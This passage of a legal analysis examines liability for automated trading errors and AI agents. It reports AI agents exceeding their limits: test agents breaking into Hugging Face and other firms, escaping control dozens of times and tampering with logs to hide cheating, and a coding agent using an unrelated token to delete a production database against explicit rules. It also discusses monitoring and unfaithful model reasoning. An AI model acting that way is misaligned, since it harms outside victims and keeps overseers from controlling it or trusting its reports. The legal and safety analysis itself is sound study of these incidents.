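In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's software had also failed to check whether the customers could pay, and it sold 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

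At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades the same day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a website notice that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed.

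That left the defence of unilateral mistake, which has two forms in Singapore. Under the common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, more flexible rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show what B2C2 knew about trades that no human had seen.

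### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They reasoned first that both sides had chosen to trade through programs, knowing that they would not see the terms in advance, and that a contract still formed when one program's offer met the other's acceptance.

B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at the state of mind of Boonen, who had decided those outputs when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew or should have known at that time that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

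Boonen did not need to foresee the exact mistake. The majority considered it enough if a programmer anticipated that kind of mistake and designed the software to exploit it. The judges also considered knowledge gained after he wrote the code. If he had learned of Quoine's fault before the trades and left his software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted too.

The evidence favoured him. The trial judge found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had reduced it twice, first from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had never seriously considered that anyone would accept it. His email did not matter because it showed only what he thought after the trades.

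The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Pulsar and Tomita were wrong about how the exchange would work, but both programs had produced exactly the prices they were designed to produce. Quoine lost on the contract claim but defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin in trust for B2C2.

The best argument for this result is that it gives traders certainty. B2C2 and the other traders could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades, but did not. If a court later adds that right, no trader can be sure that a completed deal will stand.

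### The dissent looks to a reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought a court should ask whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have concluded that the trades resulted from a gross error. Boonen's email made the answer obvious, because it showed that he had identified a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades.

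Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and objected that the majority's approach left out the facts that normally reveal a mistake. A human buyer who sees a price per pound in a market where everyone quotes per piece can tell that the seller has made a mistake. Under the majority's test, Boonen would have had to know months earlier that any trade at his fallback price would be a mistake, which hardly any programmer could believe.

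Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not think this justified giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. He noted that the same trades could have happened without any carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because Mance agreed that the common law defence failed, as Cheong and Zou point out in a 2025 article in the *UNSW Law Journal*. He relied on equity because it lets a judge refuse to cancel a deal if an innocent person has since bought the goods. B2C2's software had resold just under a third of the bitcoin before the reversal, but nobody argued that this should prevent Quoine from undoing the trades.

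On these facts, Mance's argument is more persuasive than the majority's. The majority is right that traders need to rely on completed deals, but hardly anyone relies on being paid 250 times the market price. Certainty would be a stronger reason to enforce a trade at two or three times the market price, because people could honestly disagree about whether that price was a mistake.

### Both tests applied to an AI agent

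Suppose the dental clinic's AI agent misreads a price list and offers $80 a box for gloves that cost $8. The supplier's AI agent accepts at two in the morning, and both companies find out when they open.

Under the majority's test, the clinic would have to show that a person on the supplier's side had the necessary knowledge, but it is hard to say who that would be. The developer's engineers trained a general-purpose model without considering glove sales. The system provider built a sales agent for hundreds of businesses. The supplier's manager only told the agent to sell at a good profit. None of them chose how the agent should respond to an absurdly high offer, whereas Boonen had chosen the number 10 and could explain why.

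The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and AI agents generally are not deterministic. Boonen's state of mind was useful evidence because he understood what his program would do. An engineer usually couldn't predict an AI model's answers that way, even if the model were set to give the same answer to the same input every time.

If a court applied the programmer test anyway, the supplier would almost always win because no human would have known anything relevant. The less the supplier specified, the lower its risk of liability would be. IMDA raises a similar concern in its paper, that those who control an AI agent could disclaim liability by arguing that it behaved unexpectedly.

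Part of the test would still work. If the supplier's manager noticed that the agent regularly accepts offers that are obviously mistakes, and left it running because the deals are profitable, the majority's reasoning about knowledge acquired after programming would apply. An instruction to look for buyers who have misread the price list would be even clearer evidence.

Unlike B2C2's software, the supplier's AI agent could write in its log that the buyer has probably made an error and that it should accept quickly. If a human sales clerk had thought this, the law would ordinarily treat the clerk's knowledge as the supplier's. That rule applies to legal agents, and software is not one. The log also may not accurately reflect why the AI agent accepted. But the trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own."

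The clinic could cancel under the reasonable-trader test, because anyone who sells gloves would recognize $80 a box as an error. A judge would not need to know how either agent worked, or whether it would have done the same thing twice.

But this test depends on having a normal deal to compare with. Ether had a market price, and Boonen was connected to 15 exchanges that displayed it. There is no market price for a sponsorship like Heyneman's in Davos, so the organizers would not have known from the sum alone that anything was wrong. IMDA's paper adds that making the outcome depend on what a court considered commercially reasonable would reduce commercial certainty.

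A strange deal may also be deliberate. An AI agent might overpay for gloves to get a discount on dental drills, or to keep a supplier during a shortage. If agents come to negotiate many ordinary deals, a human trader's surprise at a deal will be weaker evidence that something went wrong.

Despite these weaknesses, the dissent's approach suits AI agents better when a contract is plainly absurd. It also fills a gap in the UNCITRAL model law's rule on unexpected actions, which leaves open how a judge should decide what a party "should have known" when nobody was awake. Mance would ask what a reasonable person would have known if they had been awake.

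American courts might focus on who took the risk. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a mistaken party cannot escape a contract if it bore the risk of that mistake, for example by going ahead when it knew its information was limited. The supplier could argue that the clinic did this when it let unpredictable software make offers overnight. The clinic would reply that it accepted the risk of a poor bargain, not of paying ten times the price to a seller that could see the error.

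In May 2026, IMDA's paper still described it as an open question whether the analysis in *Quoine* would apply to AI agents.

### Intent in the design of a program

In criminal cases, courts have found intent in the design of trading software. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) concerned spoofing, which federal law defines as offering to buy or sell with the intent to cancel the offer before anyone accepts.

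Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia used two programs he had commissioned to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. In one example, his software placed an order to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at steadily rising prices, which made demand look strong and pushed the price up. Once the five contracts sold, it pushed the price down by placing orders to sell 184 contracts, so that he could buy five back for less. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning Coscia $1.4 million.

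Coscia had not thought about each of those orders, but he had decided what the programs would do. They cancelled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when anyone accepted even part of it, or when the small order on the other side was complete. The appeals court wrote that these rules together "clearly indicate an intent to cancel."

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The trading records supported his testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders accepted about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones.

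Coscia argued that his orders were real and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The court answered that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing an order, but Coscia never wanted anyone to accept the large orders. Investigators had earlier asked him why the program treated large and small orders differently, and he said, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence.

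In both *Coscia* and *Quoine*, the judges treated a person's state of mind when designing a program as relevant to its later actions. Boonen's innocent reason for his fallback price helped the company that profited in *Quoine*, while the cancellation rules in *Coscia* helped the prosecution because they made little sense unless Coscia wanted a decoy.

If a trader tells an AI agent to make as much money as possible and the agent works out spoofing for itself, the order records might look just like Coscia's. But no human would have written the cancellation rules, and no designer could testify about a decoy. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended the cancellations. The best evidence might be that the trader saw the pattern, understood it and kept the agent running. A trader who never looked at the records would be much harder to convict, although a regulator could still ask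 why nobody was checking.

### Missing controls and no intent at all

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this happened.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched the old code on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that told the old code to stop once an order was complete, and had not retested it.

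When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

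Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

The SEC did not need to show that anyone knew about or intended the trades. Its market access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of trading directly on the exchanges. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the program with those coming in, and no company-wide limit that would automatically stop trading. It also had no written procedure for a second person to check new code on this system, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

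The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC called the violations "willful" in its order, but explained in a footnote that this means only that a person knows what they are doing, not that they know they are breaking a rule.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking more generally how it would stop erroneous orders. The SEC criticized this narrow response, and a court could similarly criticize a company that fixes one failure in an AI agent but ignores the tendency that caused it.

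Liability for missing controls is the easiest of these approaches to apply to an AI agent. Knight's program was ordinary software with a fault, but the SEC's reasoning does not depend on that. A limit that stops all trading at a set amount works whether the orders come from forgotten code or an AI agent's new plan.

### From a bad trade to a break-in

These cases make it hard for a company to disown a contract just because its software made it without human review. Knight had to absorb the loss on its trades, and State Farm had to honour its policy. Even Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades only because the error was obvious and the bitcoin could be returned.

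Z, the cloud provider in Alice's case, has no contract to enforce or cancel. If it relies on a rule that requires intent, such as Germany's computer crime provisions, neither test from *Quoine* helps it much. Under the programmer test, Z would have to find someone at Y or at the developer who knew what the assistant would do. The reasonable-trader test would, if anything, help the defendants, because a reasonable person who learned of the break-in would conclude that Alice had never wanted it.

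Y's design choices might still be evidence of intent, as Coscia's were. If Y had told the assistant to get past any login screen by any means, a court could infer that Y intended unauthorized access. Test results showing that the assistant sometimes got around restrictions would help Z prove carelessness but not intent, because knowing that something may happen usually doesn't amount to intending it. The majority in *Quoine* made a similar distinction when it asked both whether the programmer knew of that kind of mistake and whether he was trying to exploit it.

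Z's best comparison is therefore with Knight, although the market access rule covers only brokers and the SEC's order did not compensate the traders who got worse prices that morning. Z would have to bring a negligence claim and use the case to illustrate what careful companies do. Y could have compared the assistant's actions with Alice's request, set limits that stopped it automatically, and planned how to shut it down. Letting someone watch would not be enough. Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen could not stop the orders and did not display the limits that Knight was exceeding.

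## Whether a company is at fault for a break-in it did not order: the Hugging Face lawsuits

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is a real victim in roughly Z's position. On July 16, 2026, it announced a break-in. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking ability, and that no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 AI agents in the test took part.

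Other companies soon reported similar incidents. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

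In Alice's case, the user, the system provider and the developer can all blame each other. OpenAI filled all three roles, because it trained the models, built the agents and gave them their task. The lawsuits are therefore mainly about whether OpenAI was at fault in a way the law recognizes.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. It accuses the company of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. That statute lets the computer's owner sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and treats a breach of another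 statute as unlawful.

LASST has two theories about who knew about the break-in. One is that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (complaint quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to decisions people made, such as turning off safeguards against hacking and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

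In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court defined willful blindness as believing a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. California's courts don't have to apply that definition to a California statute. If they do, LASST will need evidence of something worse than poor monitoring, such as a manager who suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and told staff not to check.

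The group wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without authorization. It does not ask for damages, which it could not get under the Unfair Competition Law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit."

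LASST could lose before a judge considers fault. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but refused to count money spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can argue that responding to AI incidents is part of LASST's normal work. Hugging Face would not have this problem, but it isn't a party to the case.

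### California's suit

California sued in the same court on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He does not allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

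Three allegations matter most for fault. The first is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The second is that it learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The third is that it has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight, which would be a wrong even if no agent had escaped.

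California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring it to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, while counting each of a million misled users could bring it to $2.5 billion.

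OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over problems that other major AI firms share, and described an "extensive and transparent effort" to fix them (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Bonta disputes that the effort was transparent, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

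Pointing out that other firms have the same problem is a weak defence, because a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time didn't carry radios.

No ruling in LASST's case had made the news by early December 2026, and California's case was then less than three weeks old.

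### Intentional access in federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal statute that seems to fit a break-in most directly, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also lets victims sue. But according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), which draws on Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

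Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

American law can hold a company criminally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, if they act at least partly for its benefit. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to get a better test score for OpenAI, prosecutors could have attributed their intent to the company. They can't do the same with AI agents unless a court treats an agent like an employee, which no court has done.

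According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ohm testified that hacking laws are poorly equipped for such cases. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that a CFAA charge would not be the place to start under the current statute. Sokhansanj (2026) likewise writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

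The statute is poorly suited to break-ins that a company did not plan. Intent is less of an obstacle when the company builds an agent to enter a particular site, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing with its shopping agent.

### Recklessness and earlier warnings

Cohen and colleagues think one part of the CFAA could avoid this problem. It covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." In their view, running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless.

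It could, but recklessness in that provision applies only to how the defendant caused the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI denies that it was.

Their two precedents share a weakness, since both defendants intended the access and misjudged the consequences, whereas OpenAI says it never intended the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Robert Morris did not direct each copy or expect so much damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had meant to send but that had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

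*Morris* would fit better if OpenAI had told its agents to attack whatever they could reach. The agents did have instructions to hack, but a company may hack its own test system, so an instruction to do that shows no intent to enter anyone else's. Which computer the agents hacked is probably decisive under this statute, though a prosecutor might argue that it makes little difference.

A June 2026 executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization." The order doesn't help prosecutors prove intent, because they must first show that the access was illegal.

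Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, makes a stronger argument. The first company whose agents broke into something could say it didn't know they might, but Kajunju told CyberScoop that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing."

The argument has some force against a company that carries on as before, but it stretches the meaning of intent. Suppose a company runs a million tests and expects one in 100,000 to end in a break-in. It can be almost certain of about ten break-ins without having reason to expect one from any particular test. American courts are reluctant to call such statistical knowledge intent. A construction company, for example, does not intend an injury just because it is nearly sure that someone will get hurt while it builds a skyscraper.

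OpenAI would be in a different position if one of its engineers saw the agents using strangers' systems in early July and let the test continue, because the company would then have known about the access while it was happening. A court could treat this like the majority's example in *Quoine* of a programmer who learns about the other side's mistake and leaves the software running. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI "ignored" the signs, which might amount to knowledge or willful blindness, or "missed" them, which is only carelessness.

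LASST lists an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of shared code, but the public learned of it only after July. The attack is evidence of what OpenAI knew when the Hugging Face test began only if the company had already learned of it internally. The attack is still relevant to LASST's request for an injunction, which depends on whether the agents are likely to break out again.

### Claims that need no intent

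Hugging Face's choice of law would affect both what it had to prove and what it could win. Other claimants have different options:

| Law | State of mind required | Who can sue | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Intentional access | Victims, usually with losses of at least $5,000 in a year | Compensation, injunction |
| California's computer-access statute | Knowing access | The owner or lessee of the computer | Compensation, injunction |
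| Negligence | None, but a lack of reasonable care | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty | Compensation, rarely for purely financial loss |
| Unfair Competition Law | None for an unfair practice | People who lost money or property, and public prosecutors | Injunction, restitution, and penalties for prosecutors only |
| Public nuisance | Knowledge of the hazard, in some cases | Public authorities, and people with a special injury | Mainly an order to remove the hazard |

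A victim of hacking typically has to pay for an investigation and repairs, and loses business. The CFAA expressly counts these losses, so a claimant who can prove intent avoids the usual rule against recovering pure economic loss. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone knew about the attack, but because of that rule it might recover nothing even if OpenAI was plainly careless.

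In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a gas leak had lost customers when thousands of people moved away. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover purely financial losses in negligence. Hugging Face could try to distinguish its case by arguing that the agents damaged its property. LASST alleges that they uploaded malicious files, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is unclear whether a court would count this as damage to a server that still works once someone has removed the files.

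Hugging Face would have a good case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could foresee that they might hack the wrong target. OpenAI's best answer is that with the safeguards on, the test would measure the safeguards and not the model. That justifies turning them off, and the public benefits when a developer learns what its model can do before releasing it. But turning them off also makes containment and monitoring more important. If the agents did attack Hugging Face for two and a half days before OpenAI found out, a jury would want to know whether anyone was monitoring them.

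The Unfair Competition Law only partly avoids the intent problem. If LASST argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking the computer-access statute, it must still prove a "knowing" violation of that statute. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not remove the need to prove knowledge. LASST also argues that the company acted unfairly by making outsiders bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. That claim requires no intent and is probably safer. A judge would instead have to decide when a risky test becomes an unfair business practice, and the Unfair Competition Law gives little guidance on this.

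A public nuisance claim allows the state to focus on the danger to everyone. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld three companies' liability for lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Liability did not require that they intended to poison anyone. In his complaint, Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI "knew" its models were dangerous.

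OpenAI can reply that a break-in at one company harms that company, not the public. A nuisance is public under California law if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state answers that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. That claim is more plausible after 80 incidents than after one, although the number alone doesn't show how many reached anyone outside OpenAI.

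### Judging the agents by what they did

Ayres and Balkin, the law professors whom Kolt quotes on the duty of care, would make liability depend less on intent. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI programs have no intentions, so rules that depend on intention would let the people behind these programs escape liability. They think the law should use objective standards instead. The law could require reasonable behaviour, or it could treat an actor as intending the foreseeable results of what it does. Under either standard, the people and companies that design and use the AI are responsible.

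A comparison with human security testers works well for Hugging Face. Companies hire these experts to try to break into systems, and the experts need the owner's permission. Testers who attacked a stranger's servers to improve their results would be acting unreasonably. By this comparison, OpenAI would have to pay just as a security firm would, and a court would not need to know what the models "wanted."

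The premise that AI has no intentions is disputable. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the Senate subcommittee that the agents had cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. In a human, this would be strong evidence of intent. Ramakrishnan would probably call it intent in the model too, judging by the example of the AI agent that hires a hitman. The proposal works either way, because it depends only on outward behaviour.

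Treating foreseeable results as intended is riskier than asking what was reasonable, because it would turn a careless test into intentional hacking, which can carry a prison sentence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the trial judge used a similar presumption, telling the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts." The Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because the prosecution has to prove intent. Ayres and Balkin's approach is therefore much better suited to compensation than to punishment.

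A judge can't ignore the word "intentionally" in the CFAA, even in a civil case. Negligence law already has an objective standard that courts could apply, but Hugging Face would then face the rule on financial loss again. For Hugging Face to recover that loss without proving intent, lawmakers would probably have to change the statute or write a new one.

Ohm asked the senators for new legislation, including strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. As Liu describes it, that rule would do little for Hugging Face unless Congress counted an AI platform as critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, proposed a broader principle: "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley was planning a bill to make technology companies liable for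 attacks by their agents. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA is the right fix, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He thinks it is too early for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

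The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. A misleading statement can be deceptive even if the company believed it. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the FTC could bring a deception case without deciding who was responsible for the hack.

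Ferguson thinks an AI agent is a tool, and that describing it as if it were a person helps companies avoid blame. Ferguson said in September that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

Ferguson's position is compatible with his opposition in 2024 to an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency later cancelled its order against the company. Rytr's customers would have been the ones to misuse its tool, while OpenAI was using its own. On this reasoning, Y might argue that it only sold Alice a tool, but Y also ran the tool on her behalf.

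Ferguson's view is harder to apply here because it is unclear what counts as telling a tool to do something. OpenAI told its agents to do well on a hacking test, and they attacked a company that was not part of the test. Calling the agents tools means they cannot be blamed but, as with Alice's assistant, does not show that any person was at fault. Under the tool theory, whether OpenAI was at fault therefore depends on how it ran the test.

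The FTC is also limited in what it can do for victims. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has broken a specific rule, so it would probably issue an order about future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys. Such an order could require the company to improve containment and monitoring and to keep better records of what it told its agents to do. Ferguson has already stressed the importance of audit trails. But the order would not reimburse Hugging Face for its investigation.

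## Whether records of authorization shift liability

A company that keeps better records to satisfy the FTC will also want to know whether those records would help it in a lawsuit. An authorization record is stored evidence of what someone allowed an AI agent to do, who allowed it, and what the agent then did. Alice can point to her instruction that the assistant ask before taking high-impact actions. Y can point to the terms of use, which make Alice responsible for everything the assistant does. Z, whose servers the assistant broke into, did not agree to the instruction or the terms.

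### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | What the user asked for and what they ruled out | Whether the software could reliably obey it |
| Permission setting | Which actions the system would let through | Whether anyone meant to allow each of them |
| Approval click | That someone using the account accepted what was on the screen | Whether that person read or understood it |
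| Signed mandate | That the holder of a digital key agreed to certain terms, which nobody has altered since | Whether a purchase within those terms is one the person wanted |
| Action log | What the agent did, when, and with which password or key | Why it did so |
| The model's written reasoning | What text the model produced around the time it acted | Whether that text reflects what led to the action |

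Signed mandates are the newest of these. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counts four major standards for payments by AI agents, all of which appeared within a year. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In the version published in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate", which fixes the goods and the price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price. The signature is calculated from the mandate's contents with a secret key, so it no longer matches if anyone changes even one digit of the price.

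A cart mandate is strong evidence because the shopper has agreed to a particular purchase. An intent mandate lets the agent choose the product. If a shopper signs one for a winter coat costing up to $200 and the agent buys a child's size, the mandate proves only that she accepted the price.

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a broader system in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. An AI agent would carry a digital token identifying the user, the agent and the permissions the user had granted. A website could check the token before letting the agent in, and an investigator could later trace the agent's actions to a person. The system would also turn instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules that people could review.

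*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. For example, a receptionist with no right to spend the dental clinic's money could sign a technically valid mandate. The paper proposes a registry that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company, with legal terms that software checks every time the agent acts. This would help Z identify whom to sue, but Z would still have to prove that the registered company was liable.

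### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent used a valid credential to delete data at PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses. Nobody had approved the deletion. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on a task in a test environment. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway, which hosted the database and its backups, deleted both in nine seconds.

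The agent had run into a problem with a credential, so it searched for another one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting data, without asking for confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS hadn't realized the token allowed this.

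The two records conflict on whether the deletion was authorized. Railway's system received a deletion request with a valid token, so it appeared to come from a customer. But PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent later said it had broken explicit rules against destructive actions.

Which record matters more depends on whom PocketOS blames. The rules would be central to a claim against Cursor, because Cursor built an agent that was supposed to follow them. They would matter little against Railway if Railway never saw them. The better complaint against Railway is that it let a token created for managing domains delete a business's data without a confirmation step. Railway could reply that PocketOS left a powerful credential where an AI agent could find it.

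Railway recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect. Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, PocketOS could not use that change to prove that the earlier design was careless. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to make safety improvements.

The car-rental companies did not help choose the token or write the rules. If they sued PocketOS for the interruption, it could not use its AI agent's disobedience as a defense, though its customer contracts might limit what it owed.

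### The model's account of itself

In Crane's account, the agent "confessed in writing," but it wrote that explanation after the deletion. A model can reread the conversation and produce a plausible story about what went wrong, much as it could for somebody else's mistake. It may describe the sequence of events correctly without any special insight into what caused them. The Verge similarly advised readers to treat details that came from the chatbot with some skepticism.

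Alice's evidence is better because her assistant wrote its reasoning before it broke in. But IMDA cites conflicting research on whether such text reflects how a model reached its decision.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then used more difficult hints that a model had to work through in writing, and found that the reasoning almost always revealed them. A break-in is more like METR's test because it takes many steps. But both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

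More reliable evidence might come from studying the model's internal calculations, but that would make the case slower and more expensive.

The written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Y's system produced it before the break-in, and a simple filter might have caught a message about going ahead without a sleeping user's consent. Z could therefore argue that Y had a chance to stop the assistant, without having to prove why the assistant acted.

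### Authority, care and the division of a loss

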